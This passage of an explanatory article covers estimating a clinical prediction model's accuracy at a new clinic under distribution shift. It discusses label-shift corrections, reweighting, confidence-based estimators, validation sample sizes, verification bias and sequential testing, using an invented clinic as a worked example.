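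Neither check can detect every failure. If 2.5% of the clinic's non-diseased patients have another condition that the model cannot distinguish from the disease, specificity at the usual threshold falls to 88%. The formula again gives 4.5%, which is the share of patients who have either condition. Every other threshold and maximum likelihood give the same estimate, and reweighting the development patients would show a perfect match. Only the true diagnoses of some flagged patients would reveal the second condition.

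Lipton and colleagues call their approach "one of the first things to try" even when label shift doesn't hold. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to improve a classifier and can check the result, but it is riskier for an auditor who has no local diagnoses, particularly for a rare disease, where most alerts are false alarms. A plausible estimate is then weak evidence of the true prevalence, though an impossible one is good evidence that the model behaves differently at the clinic.

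### What if the two sites label patients differently?

The estimate also depends on the developer's definition of each disease. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort breast tumours into six subtypes by gene activity. They applied it to 987 tumours from an American collection whose labelling standard has only five subtypes. The standard does not include claudin-low, which made up 9.5% of the training patients.

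The maximum-likelihood method estimated that 7.5% of the American tumours were claudin-low, although the local standard had no such class. The model had classified as claudin-low 22% of the tumours labelled basal-like and 44% of those labelled normal-like. Some of these may well have been claudin-low under the original standard, in which case the estimate was not far wrong about the biology. But it was wrong about the local labels, and the label-shift assumption did not hold, because "basal-like" covered a different set of tumours in each place.

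Liu and colleagues tested whether a program could use the model's predictions to detect that a subtype was missing from a cohort. One detector compared how well different sets of subtypes fitted the data. It wrongly flagged at least one subtype as missing in 27 of the 30 test cohorts that contained all six.

In a larger simulation of 720 cohorts, a simple rule based on the maximum-likelihood estimate did best, identifying exactly which subtypes were missing, if any, in 55% of cohorts. When some subtypes were missing and nothing else had changed, its average F1 was 0.995, so it nearly always found the right ones. The average F1 fell to 0.54 with the strongest change in patient features and a change in prevalence as well. Both kinds of difference are common between real hospitals, so an auditor could not depend on the rule.

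Merged labels may be worse than missing ones. In a simulated cohort where luminal B cases were labeled luminal A, another common subtype, the model's accuracy was 79%, which looks acceptable. Liu and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 12 percentage points higher if the model had been restricted to the labels in use.

They recommend setting the list of possible diagnoses from the local site's documentation before estimating anything. In their American collection, barring the model from predicting claudin-low raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7%. Adding the maximum-likelihood correction for prevalence raised it only to 80.7%. For a yes-or-no model, the equivalent is to check that both sites define the disease the same way. If the developer counted sepsis from billing codes and the clinic's doctors diagnose it from organ failure, the formula will at best estimate how many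 of the clinic's patients would have been billed for sepsis.

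## Can local accuracy be estimated without local diagnoses?

The estimates of 2% prevalence and 16% PPV from the clinic's alert rate both assume label shift. Suppose instead that the predictive values had carried over from the development population, so that 69% of flagged patients and 2.7% of unflagged patients have the disease. The alert rate would still fall from 26% to 11.6% if fewer patients had the features that trigger an alert, but the prevalence would be about 10% and the PPV would still be 69%.

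| Per 1,000 clinic patients | Label shift | Predictive values carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 116 | 116 |
| True alerts | 18 | 80 |
| False alerts | 98 | 36 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 24 |
| Prevalence | 2% | 10.4% |
| PPV | 16% | 69% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 77% |

Running the model in silent mode for longer would measure the alert rate more precisely, but it couldn't distinguish between the two columns, which have the same alert rate. An outside estimate of prevalence would help more. If a regional survey put the prevalence at 2%, only 20 of every 1,000 patients would have the disease, so at most 20 of the 116 alerts could be right and the PPV could not exceed about 17%. The survey still wouldn't show whether the model finds 18 of those 20 patients or 5.

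### Why no method works for every shift

Finer scores don't remove the problem. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give an example in which the inputs of diseased and non-diseased patients each follow a bell curve, and the new population mixes the same two curves in a different proportion. Either prevalence changed (label shift), or some input values became more common while the risk at each value stayed the same (covariate shift). Both explanations fit the new data exactly, but they give different error rates for every possible model. A clinic whose scores pass every check for label shift could therefore still have a covariate shift.

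They also prove that, unless the auditor assumes something about the model, labelled development data and unlabelled local data determine its local accuracy only if those data also determine the local risk for every kind of patient. For example, suppose a program flags only patients over 80 with a cough. Comparing its accuracy with that of a program that flags nobody would reveal how common the disease is in that group. So a method that could estimate any model's accuracy could also estimate the risk for every kind of patient, which would make the original model unnecessary.

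Every method below therefore relies on an assumption about what stayed the same, even if its users never state it.

### Reweighting the developer's patients

If the developer shares patient-level test data, the reweighting that helps explain a drop in accuracy can also forecast accuracy before anyone has diagnosed a local patient. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) describe this use for clinical models in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. They weight each of the developer's patients by the odds of being local, which they estimate with a membership model that leaves out the diagnosis, and then average the clinical model's errors using these weights.

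This requires that the difference between the populations be a covariate shift and that every kind of local patient also occur in the development data. The model need not be correct, because the method measures its errors whatever their cause.

In 10,000 simulations, the model's true average squared error in the target population was 45.8. The unweighted estimate was 22.5, about half the true figure, because the kinds of patients whose outcomes were hardest to predict were more common in the target population. The weighted estimate matched the true value of 45.8. The simulation was designed to meet both conditions, so it shows that the arithmetic works but doesn't test whether the conditions hold in hospitals.

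At the invented clinic, reweighting the developer's patients by whether the model flagged them gives the figures in the second column of the table, including a PPV of 69%. If the clinic actually differs by label shift, that PPV is more than four times the true value.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, acknowledge that nobody can test the first condition without local outcomes. They propose calculating how the results change as the condition fails by increasing amounts, and they apply this to data on people with stable ischaemic heart disease, a long-term narrowing of the heart's arteries. Their method uses an "exponential tilt", which for a yes-or-no diagnosis can be a single factor that multiplies every patient's odds of disease. For the invented clinic it gives:

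| Local odds of disease ÷ development odds, for the same model output | PPV | Prevalence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 10.4% | 77% |
| 1/2 | 53% | 7.4% | 84% |
| 1/4 | 36% | 4.8% | 87% |
| 4/49 (about 1/12) | 16% | 2.0% | 90% |

The first row is the reweighted estimate and the last is the estimate under label shift. If the clinic needs a PPV of at least 30%, the model passes unless the local odds are less than about a fifth of the developer's. The auditor can then ask clinicians whether a difference that large is plausible, which is easier to discuss than whether "the assumption holds". Here it clearly is, because label shift would require an even larger difference.

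### Averaging and thresholding the model's confidence

Hospitals often can't get patient-level data from the developer, but they have the model's scores. A model's confidence in a yes-or-no answer is the larger of the predicted risk and one minus that risk. If the risks are calibrated, the model's average confidence equals its accuracy.

The invented model's confidence is 69% for flagged patients and 97.3% for the others. Its average confidence at the clinic is 94%, so this method would estimate an accuracy of 94%, when under label shift it is 90%. The estimate is only four points too high, but it assumes that the predictive values carried over, which implies a PPV of 69% when the PPV under label shift is 16%. For a rare disease, an estimate of accuracy can be nearly correct even when the estimate of PPV is very wrong.

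Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which avoids treating the confidence as a literal probability:

1. On labelled development data, find the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the model's error rate.
2. On local data, measure the share of cases below that level. This is the estimated local error rate.

Local accuracy can be estimated by choosing a confidence cutoff so that the share of development patients below it equals the model's error rate on those patients. For example, if the model is wrong for 10% of development patients and 10% of those patients have a confidence below 0.65, the cutoff is 0.65. If 4% of local patients fall below it, the estimated local accuracy is 96%. The estimate is accurate only if the share of local patients below the cutoff matches the local error rate, which nobody can check without local diagnoses.

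The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in some of their experiments. Before estimating accuracy, they corrected the models' confidence on the original data.

| Test images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, kinds seen in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
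| Living things, kinds not seen in training | 26.1 | 11.4 |

Thresholding was clearly better, but its error nearly tripled when the pictures showed new kinds of living things within the familiar categories. A similar problem could arise at a clinic whose patients have an unfamiliar form of a disease. None of the experiments involved diagnosing patients.

They also describe a simple case where the method fails. A model uses one reliable feature and one unreliable one. If the reliable feature loses its most extreme values, so that more cases lie close to the dividing line, the method overestimates accuracy. A clinic that sees earlier, fainter disease would probably resemble this case, and an auditor would most want a warning there.

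### MOVAL

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, an open-source tool built largely for medical images. It is designed to estimate accuracy, sensitivity, PPV, F1 and AUROC.

They start from a weakness in the usual correction for overconfidence, which adjusts all classes in the same way. When one class is much rarer than the others, the overall confidence can then match the overall accuracy while the model remains overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. MOVAL instead fits a separate correction for each class:

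1. Take the model's raw outputs on labelled validation data from the original source and turn them into confidence scores.
2. For each class, adjust the confidence of the cases the model put in that class until the estimated performance matches the measured performance. The adjustment may be a rescaling, a subtraction or a threshold.
3. Apply the same adjustments, unchanged, to the unlabelled local cases.
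4. Calculate each measure from the adjusted probabilities. The estimated PPV, for instance, is the average probability of disease among flagged patients.
5. Average the probabilities from three such estimators, which Li and colleagues call the MOVAL Ensemble.

They tested this on six tasks in 6,572 test settings. Two tasks used artificially imbalanced collections of ordinary photographs, and one was to classify skin lesions into seven types. The other three were to outline the prostate, parts of the heart, and brain lesions on MRI scans. Many settings used artificially distorted images, but the medical tasks also included images from other hospitals or scanners.

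For the three classification tasks, the average errors in percentage points were:

| Measure estimated | Best existing method | MOVAL Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| PPV | 27.3 | 24.1 |

MOVAL improved every estimate, but the remaining errors in sensitivity and PPV are too large for most clinical decisions. With a typical error of 24 points, if the estimated PPV is 40%, the true PPV could easily be 16% or 64%.

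The results for outlining were better. The error in F1 fell from 7.1 to 3.4 points for the heart and from 16.1 to 7.7 points for the prostate and brain tasks.

The skin-lesion test is the closest to an auditor's problem. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 70% of one image collection, fitted MOVAL's corrections on the rest, and estimated accuracy on seven collections from other institutions. The average error was 3.9 points, compared with 6.9 for the best existing method that used ordinary confidence scores. But this result covers only accuracy, and seven collections are not many. Li and colleagues also used different combinations of estimators for different tasks and measures. An auditor with a new model would have to choose a combination without knowing the model's true performance, so the errors in practice may be larger.

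The conditions listed for using MOVAL are that the original and local sites label patients in the same way, and that the patients come from similar regions and demographic groups and have comparable disease patterns. It works best if the prevalence is the same too. MOVAL is mainly meant for a change of scanner or imaging protocol, so it excludes much of what makes the invented clinic difficult.

Li and colleagues describe the class-by-class correction as comparatively robust to changes in prevalence. In one of their tests, on photographs from only the two rarest classes, the correction reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to call the estimate robust. For a yes-or-no model with only two scores, correcting each class to match its accuracy sets the confidence to the developer's PPV for flagged patients and to the developer's NPV for the rest.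 At the invented clinic, the estimated PPV would again be 69%.

They write that performance is "not identifiable in general without assumptions" that connect confidence at the original site to correctness at the new one. They advise treating the PPV estimate as only indicative when the disease is very rare or the prevalence has changed. They recommend manual review or more labelling if the estimate falls below the acceptable level, different confidence scores disagree strongly, or the estimated prevalence is far from the original. A fall in prevalence from 20% to 2% would meet the last condition from the start.

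### When patients and records change together

All these methods have trouble when several things change at once. Suppose a hospital's lactate results stop reaching a sepsis model, and the software fills in a normal value, just as winter brings in older patients. The auditor sees more normal lactates and higher ages, but only the rise in age reflects a real change in the patients.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. It compared reweighting with optimal transport, which matches each new case to a similar labelled case and uses that case's outcome. Optimal transport assumes that the recorded features changed but the outcomes did not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

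| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault that set activity to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only for the kind of change it assumes. When both kinds of change happened, assuming that performance had stayed the same was more accurate than either method.

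An alternative method reproduces each change separately on labelled data. An engineer uses the system's logs to find out what went wrong, such as what share of records are missing a value, and introduces the same fault into the old labelled records. The engineer then reweights those records using only features that the fault did not affect, runs the model on them and scores it against the known outcomes. On 12 public data sets with added missing values, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for reweighting alone and 0.048 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 estimate.

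Leest and colleagues created the faults themselves and mostly specified them for the method. When four faults occurred together and only some were specified, the error grew with the number left unspecified. In a simulated 12 weeks of monitoring, the method also failed to detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but the same failure could occur in a clinic during an outbreak.

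The approach still seems promising for hospitals, since Kopanitsa found that missing and late inputs explained much more of the loss of calibration than measured changes in patients did. An auditor could ask whether the hospital's software records when each input arrived and whether the software filled in the value itself.

### Prevalence and a few features changing together

Another option is to assume that prevalence and a few features changed while everything else stayed the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this sparse joint shift. If I is the short list of features that changed and R is the rest, the assumption is:

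P_dev(X_R | X_I, Y) = P_target(X_R | X_I, Y)

If age is the only feature on the list, label shift must hold within each age group but need not hold overall.

Suppose the invented model has a sensitivity of 90% at every age, but a specificity of 95% in younger patients and 85% in older ones. The development population had equal numbers of younger and older non-diseased patients, so the model's overall specificity there was 90%. At another clinic, 80% of the patients are older and 2% of each age group have the disease. The alert rate is 6.7% among younger patients and 16.5% among older ones, or 14.5% overall. Putting the overall figures into the prevalence formula gives an estimated prevalence of 5.7% and a forecast PPV of 35%. Using the formula separately for each age group gives the correct prevalence of 2% in both, and an overall PPV of 12%.

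Here the auditor already knows that age is the feature that matters. SEES, a method from Chen and colleagues, is designed to identify the relevant features itself. It searches for weights that depend only on the diagnosis and a few features, and that make the development patients' features match the local ones. It then applies these weights to the developer's labelled patients to estimate the model's local performance. On real data sets with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

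The list of changed features has to be short, because if more than half the features may have changed, more than one answer may fit the data. Tasche (2023) shows in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* that when the list includes every feature, any change satisfies the assumption. He also found that Chen and colleagues' algorithms have inconsistencies that could prevent them from finding the best solution. Even a short list cannot include severity if nobody recorded it.

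### A reason to test, but not a reason to approve

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate two questions that hospitals tend to merge. A statistical test can detect whether the patients' data have changed without using diagnoses, but testing whether the model's performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount requires local diagnoses. They call the assumption of unchanged risk "typically unverifiable in practice" without an explicit test. They also cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. For many hospitals, an estimate made without diagnoses may therefore be the only monitoring available.

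An estimate made without local diagnoses is useful as a warning because a false warning does little harm. If the estimated PPV falls below the level the clinic set in advance, the auditor can delay the launch and establish the diagnoses of some local patients. If the warning was wrong, the clinic has lost some time and paid for some tests. The clinic should not reject the model on the estimate alone, because the estimate may be too low. For example, the label-shift forecast is too low when the disease is rarer at the clinic and the model's specificity is higher there.

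A favourable estimate should not count as approval, because it is right only if its assumption holds, and the auditor would need local diagnoses to check that. When the assumption fails, the model can look better than it is. Fainter disease can make thresholded confidence too optimistic, and a look-alike condition raises both the estimated prevalence and the forecast PPV. At the invented clinic, reweighting and average confidence would both support a PPV of 69%, but their agreement would be weak evidence because they share an assumption. The auditor should calculate at least one estimate under label shift and one under covariate shift. If the two lead to different decisions, the auditor can't use unlabelled data to choose between them.

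A sudden change in a site's estimated accuracy may be better evidence than the first estimate there. If the estimate has been steady for a year and drops in a week, the definition of the disease probably hasn't changed, so the auditor can start by checking the scanner, the data feed and the mix of patients.

### Models that answer in free text

These methods need a model that chooses from a fixed list of classes or predicts a number, and most also need a score for each case. A language model that reads a patient's notes may instead write a paragraph that lists three possible diagnoses, calls one unlikely and recommends a blood test. Auditors can't calculate an alert rate until they decide which answers count as alerts. The model's word probabilities don't solve this problem, because the model can express the same diagnosis in many ways, and a low probability may reflect unusual phrasing rather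 than doubt about the disease.

Dolin and colleagues exclude language models because, they argue, monitoring is still an unsolved problem even for predictive models. Li and colleagues leave for future work broader tests on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many newer tools rely on.

An auditor could have clinicians or a second program sort each answer into "raises the disease" or "does not", and treat the sorted answers as the output of a yes-or-no model. The sorting would add errors, and a small change in the prompt or the model version could alter the alert rate without a change in the patients. The prevalence formula would also require the model's specificity, which a developer who tested only on exam questions and published cases cannot supply.

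## How many local patients must be diagnosed, and which ones?

Only local diagnoses can show how well the hypothetical model works at the new clinic, and a rare disease means that many patients must be diagnosed. At 2% prevalence, the auditor must diagnose about 5,000 randomly chosen patients to find 100 who have the disease. If the model flags 90 of those 100, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 84% to 96%. In the development population, 500 patients would have given the same precision.

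The other measures need fewer patients for a precise estimate. The same 5,000 patients include 4,900 without the disease, enough to estimate specificity to within one percentage point. The 580 flagged patients are enough to estimate PPV to within about three percentage points.

### Sample sizes for each measure

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula for the number of patients each measure needs. Two of them are:

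patients for sensitivity = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

patients for PPV = PPV² × (1 − PPV) / (SE² × prevalence × sensitivity)

SE is the standard error the auditor is willing to accept, which is the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. Whittle and colleagues suggest a width of at most 10 percentage points. For the invented model this gives:

| Measure | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
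|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 692 | 6,915 |
| Specificity | 173 | 142 |
| PPV | 1,259 | 1,737 |

If the clinic cares only about the PPV, it can run the model on all 1,737 patients and diagnose just the 200 or so whom the model flags.

The formula for the NPV gives a sample size of four patients, which is far too few. It relies on a normal approximation that Whittle and colleagues warn is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1, and the clinic's NPV should be about 99.8%. An interval 10 percentage points wide would also be useless here, because even random alerts would give an NPV of 98%.

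### The rule of 100 events

Researchers long relied on the simpler rule that a validation needs at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached this rule in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from a large data set and testing six published models on them.

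Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) accept this as a starting point in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, but argue that the right number depends on the model and the setting. Their example is a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% did. They calculated that estimating its AUROC needs 347 patients, but estimating its calibration slope needs 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The old rule would have required only 233 patients. If the new patients were more similar to one another than the earlier patients were, estimating the slope would need more than 949.

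Small samples can make a good model look badly calibrated. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validations of the COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, assuming its predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated share who deteriorated still ranged from about 60% to 100%.

For rare outcomes the recommended numbers can become very large. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of a risk score for ovarian cancer surgery, applies Riley and colleagues' method to three possible outcomes of an operation. With a model whose AUROC is 0.7, validation would take 416 patients for an outcome that affects half of them, 1,538 for one that affects 20%, and 18,839 for deaths, at 2%. The last two figures come from the ratio of observed to predicted cases:

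patients = (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. The study aimed to estimate the ratio to within about 10%, which at the invented clinic would mean distinguishing a prevalence of 1.8% from one of 2.2%. Few clinics need that much precision. Accepting an error of about 20% reduces the requirement to 4,900 patients, 98 of them with the disease, so the old rule is about right in this case.

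How precise a study must be depends on the decision it has to inform. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) returned to the COVID-19 model in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*. They found that a study would need 306 patients to have a 90% chance of correctly identifying the strategy with the highest net benefit (using the model, treating everyone or treating no one), and 1,181 to have a 90% chance of meeting all their precision targets. They recommended 522, the number needed without the calibration slope target, because going from 522 to 1,181 would add only 8.8% to the expected gain in net benefit.

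The same reasoning applies to the clinic. If staff will accept a PPV of 10% or more and the true PPV is 16%, about 170 diagnosed alerts should be enough to show that the model passes. If their minimum is 15%, the auditor would need about 19,000, but then the model is so close to the minimum that the choice hardly matters.

### Choosing whom to diagnose

Suppose the clinic has run the model on 5,000 patients and can diagnose 1,080 of them. The model flagged 580, of whom about 90 have the disease, and left 4,420 unflagged, of whom about 10 do. An obvious plan is to diagnose every flagged patient and 500 of the others chosen at random.

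Those 500 patients would include about one missed case on average. Each sampled patient represents 8.84 unflagged patients (4,420 / 500), so the estimated sensitivity would be 100% with no missed cases in the sample, 91% with one, 84% with two and 77% with three. The auditor would find none about three times in ten and conclude that the model misses nobody.

The scores can help if missed cases tend to fall just below the threshold. Suppose nine of the ten missed cases are among the 442 unflagged patients with the highest scores. The table compares several plans, with margins equal to half the width of an approximate 95% interval, in percentage points.

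| Patients diagnosed | Missed cases found, on average | Margin for sensitivity | Margin for PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,080 at random | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| All 580 flagged, 500 random unflagged | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| All 580 flagged, 250 just below the threshold, 250 other unflagged | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 200 flagged, all 442 just below the threshold, 438 other unflagged | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Diagnosing every flagged patient gives a less precise estimate of sensitivity than choosing patients at random, because it leaves fewer diagnoses for the unflagged patients, who account for nearly all the uncertainty. The last plan comes close to the precision of diagnosing everyone, with about a fifth as many diagnoses.

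The auditor must correct for the deliberate selection by weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance of being chosen. In the last plan, a flagged patient counts 2.9 times (580 / 200), a patient just below the threshold once, and any other unflagged patient 9.1 times. If the auditor finds 31 cases among the flagged patients, 9 just below the threshold and none among the other unflagged patients, the weighted sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 9), or 91%. Without weights it would be 31 / 40, or 78%.

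The plan depends on a guess about where the missed cases are. If they were spread evenly over the unflagged scores, its margin of error for sensitivity would be 16 points, wider than a random sample's. This could easily happen if the disease takes an unfamiliar form at the clinic and the model gives those patients very low scores. The auditor should therefore always diagnose a fair number of low-scoring patients. The reference standard must also be very accurate, because each healthy person in that group whom it wrongly labels as diseased would count as nine missed cases.

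### Combining a few diagnoses with many predictions

The model's predictions for undiagnosed patients also carry some information. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them without trusting them. To estimate prevalence, for example, the auditor diagnoses a random sample and calculates:

estimate = average predicted risk of all patients + average of (true outcome − predicted risk) among diagnosed patients

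The invented model's uncorrected scores average 10.4% at the clinic. The second term would average −8.4 percentage points among diagnosed patients, which brings the estimate back to 2%. As long as the diagnosed patients are a random sample, the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the predictions are.

Bad predictions still widen the margin of error. If 500 of 5,000 patients were diagnosed, the margin would be 1.9 points with the predictions and 1.2 with the diagnoses alone. A later version of the method prevents this by multiplying the predictions by a factor estimated from the data, here about 0.2. The predictions then help only as much as about 60 extra diagnoses would, because most patients flagged at the clinic are healthy, so an alert is weak evidence of disease. The method would reduce the number of diagnoses needed by more where a model's predictions are nearly as good as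 a diagnosis.

### When only flagged patients get the confirming test

Hospitals often try to avoid the cost of a study by using diagnoses already in their records. Doctors are much more likely to order a biopsy or scan after a positive result, so the records include most of the cases a test catches and few of those it misses. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this problem, called verification bias, in 54% of 112 diagnostic studies in leading journals.

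Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer on biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 / 60, or 58%. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that assumes the people without a biopsy had cancer as often as those with the same scan result who had one:

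1. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 50/75 have cancer, which makes about 67.
2. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 5/40 have cancer, which makes 50.
3. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%.
4. The same steps for people without cancer give a specificity of 350 / 383, or 91%.

The uncorrected figures describe a scan that seldom misses cancer but raises many false alarms, which is the opposite of the truth.

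The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the number of missed cases found by biopsy. It would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the confirming test and the true AUROC was 0.75. The middle 95% of corrected AUROCs ran from 0.58 to 0.86, roughly the precision of a study with 100 people who all had the test. Testing more people didn't help if the extra tests went to those with high scores.

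The assumption can also fail badly when doctors choose whom to investigate for reasons that the model's result doesn't capture. Suppose the clinic diagnoses all 580 flagged patients and finds 90 cases. Its doctors also investigate 100 unflagged patients whose symptoms worry them and find four more. The uncorrected sensitivity is 90 / 94, or 96%. The correction assumes that 4% of all 4,420 unflagged patients have the disease, or 177 people, and gives a sensitivity of 34%, although the true figure is 90%.

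Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, therefore repeat the advice to give the reference test to a random share of people who test negative. In their data from a trial of three screening tests for prostate cancer, 403 men had all three tests, and doctors recommended a biopsy if any was positive. Of the men who tested negative on all three, 220 had no biopsy and only one did, because separate software had flagged something on his scan. The Begg and Greenes formula would assign his biopsy result to all 220.

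A common compromise is to follow unflagged patients for a year and count them as healthy if nobody diagnoses the disease. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, calculated that a breast screening test with a true sensitivity of 86% would appear to have a sensitivity of about 98% if follow-up found only one in ten of the cancers it missed. They cite a large trial in which both screening tests and the usual year of follow-up missed 81 of 335 cancers. Those 81 were found only because the investigators had planned a longer follow-up.

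### Intensive-care records with selective testing

A developer's records can suffer from selective testing at the same time as the local patients differ from the developer's. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tackle both problems together. They assume that the developer's hospital has diagnoses for some patients, chosen by its doctors, and that the new hospital has none. Each diagnosed patient gets the product of two weights:

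weight = (how common such patients are at the new hospital / at the original one) × (1 / chance that such a patient was tested)

If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital and doctors test one in four such patients, each one tested counts eight times. The method also predicts the model's error for each kind of patient and uses the weights to correct those predictions. This makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in either the weights or the predicted errors.

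Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive-care records from four US hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its average error at the other three, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the first experiment they simulated the outcomes and the doctors' choices, so they knew the model's true error. Their method was the least biased at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for the different patients, or only for selective testing, could be clearly wrong, although at two of the hospitals one of them had an overall error similar to that of Ulichney and Coston's method.

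The second experiment used four real laboratory results, such as raised troponin (a sign of heart damage), which the records show only if a doctor ordered the test. The methods often disagreed, but nobody knows the true error, so this experiment can't show which method was right.

The method assumes that doctors' choices about whom to test depend only on recorded features and that the shift is a covariate shift. Neither assumption can be tested with the available data. When Ulichney and Coston let a hidden factor influence both the testing and the outcome, every method became more biased as that influence grew. A doctor's unrecorded worry about a patient is such a factor. The covariate shift assumption also fails at the invented clinic, where the shift is a change in prevalence at fixed severity. The method is probably the best use of selective records when new diagnoses are impossible, but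 diagnosing a few hundred randomly chosen local patients would require fewer assumptions.

### Silent trials

Running a model in silent mode removes one source of verification bias, because alerts that staff don't see can't influence whom they test. Hidden alerts also can't change the outcome by prompting early treatment. But doctors will still test the patients who worry them most, so the auditor has to arrange the extra diagnoses in advance, including some for unflagged patients.

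Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose that a hospital test the model first on the hospital's past records, or skip this step if it has none. The hospital then runs the model silently, compares its outputs with the true diagnoses, and uses these data to adjust it. After launch, the hospital repeats the validation regularly. They borrow this approach from software engineering, where teams routinely monitor and retrain models in use.

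Even a small amount of local data may be valuable for adjusting a model, but it can't confirm the model's sensitivity to a rare disease. The hospital also shouldn't adjust and test the model on the same patients, because the adjusted model will look better on them than on new ones.

Youssef and colleagues argue that repeated local checks can also account for how staff respond to alerts, which differs between teams and over time. A silent trial can't measure this, so it has to be checked after launch. If five in six alerts are false, staff may start to ignore them, and then the model's sensitivity matters much less than the share of alerts they act on.

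Youssef and colleagues' proposal departs less from tradition than its title implies. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) also recommends a test on a representative sample from the target population, but calls it external validation. It makes an exception if the development data are representative enough, and it counts new data from later years as a suitable sample. In practice, the two proposals differ on repeated testing, where Youssef and colleagues have the stronger case because the systems Kopanitsa tracked lost calibration quickly.

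### Checking results as diagnoses arrive

Repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test raise the false-alarm rate. At the 5% level, the rate is 5% if the auditor looks once, but about 19% if the auditor looks after each of ten batches of diagnoses and stops at the first significant result.

Some newer tests remain valid however often the auditor looks. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, designed one for someone who already has a proposed correction for a change in prevalence and wants to know whether new diagnoses support it. For the clinic, the question would be whether an alert means a 69% probability of disease, as the developer's data imply, or 16%, as the correction for 2% prevalence implies. The auditor proceeds as follows:

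1. Start with a total of 1.
2. For each diagnosed alert, divide the probability of the result under the correction by its probability without the correction. A false alert gives 0.845 / 0.308, or 2.75. A true alert gives 0.155 / 0.692, or 0.22.
3. Multiply the total by that number.
4. Stop and accept the correction if the total ever exceeds 20.

If the uncorrected 69% were right, the total would have at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, no matter how many alerts the auditor checked. Three false alerts in a row are enough to push the total past 20. If the correction is right, the auditor will need about five diagnosed alerts on average to reach that point.

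So few patients are enough because the test only compares the corrected predictions with the original ones. Choi stresses that a positive result supports the correction over the original predictions but doesn't measure the size of the shift. In this example, any true PPV below about 40% would eventually lead the auditor to accept the correction to 16%. The auditor must also choose the correction before seeing the diagnoses, but can estimate it from the clinic's alert rate in other patients.

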